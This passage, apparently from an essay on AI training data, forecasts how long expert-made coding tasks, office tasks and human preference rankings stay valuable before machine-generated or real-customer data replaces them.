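| Coding tasks | One to two years for routine bug fixes; longer for judging good design | Software now builds more than 100,000 coding environments at a time | Developers' models stop improving on machine-made tasks but still improve on bought ones |
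| Office tasks | Until models pass them, for a single task; three to five years for demand, with less writing and more checking | Only 42% of the machine-made office tasks that had passed Reflection's first check also passed its second | Machine-written tasks train a model as well as expert-written ones in a controlled comparison |

Rankings will probably stay useful for longer than their age might suggest because they record what people want. A better model can correct a bookkeeper's arithmetic, but not a reader's opinion about which of two jokes is funnier. Models may learn to predict these opinions, and developers would then need new human rankings only occasionally, to check whether tastes had changed.

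Surge's studies don't compare expert-written rubrics and office tasks with machine-written ones, a comparison that would settle the matter. The fairest test would use two sets with the same total cost and cover work that neither set includes. Developers may already have run this experiment without publishing the results. If the machine-written set produced better results, the forecast of three to five years for office tasks would be much too long.

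Almost every estimate in the table would be shorter if a model that learned mainly from the consequences of its work for real customers beat one trained on expert-made tasks. Silver and Sutton would then have been right about more than the volume of data. Developers would have little reason to pay a bookkeeper to invent mistakes for training tasks, because their models would encounter real mistakes in customers' work.
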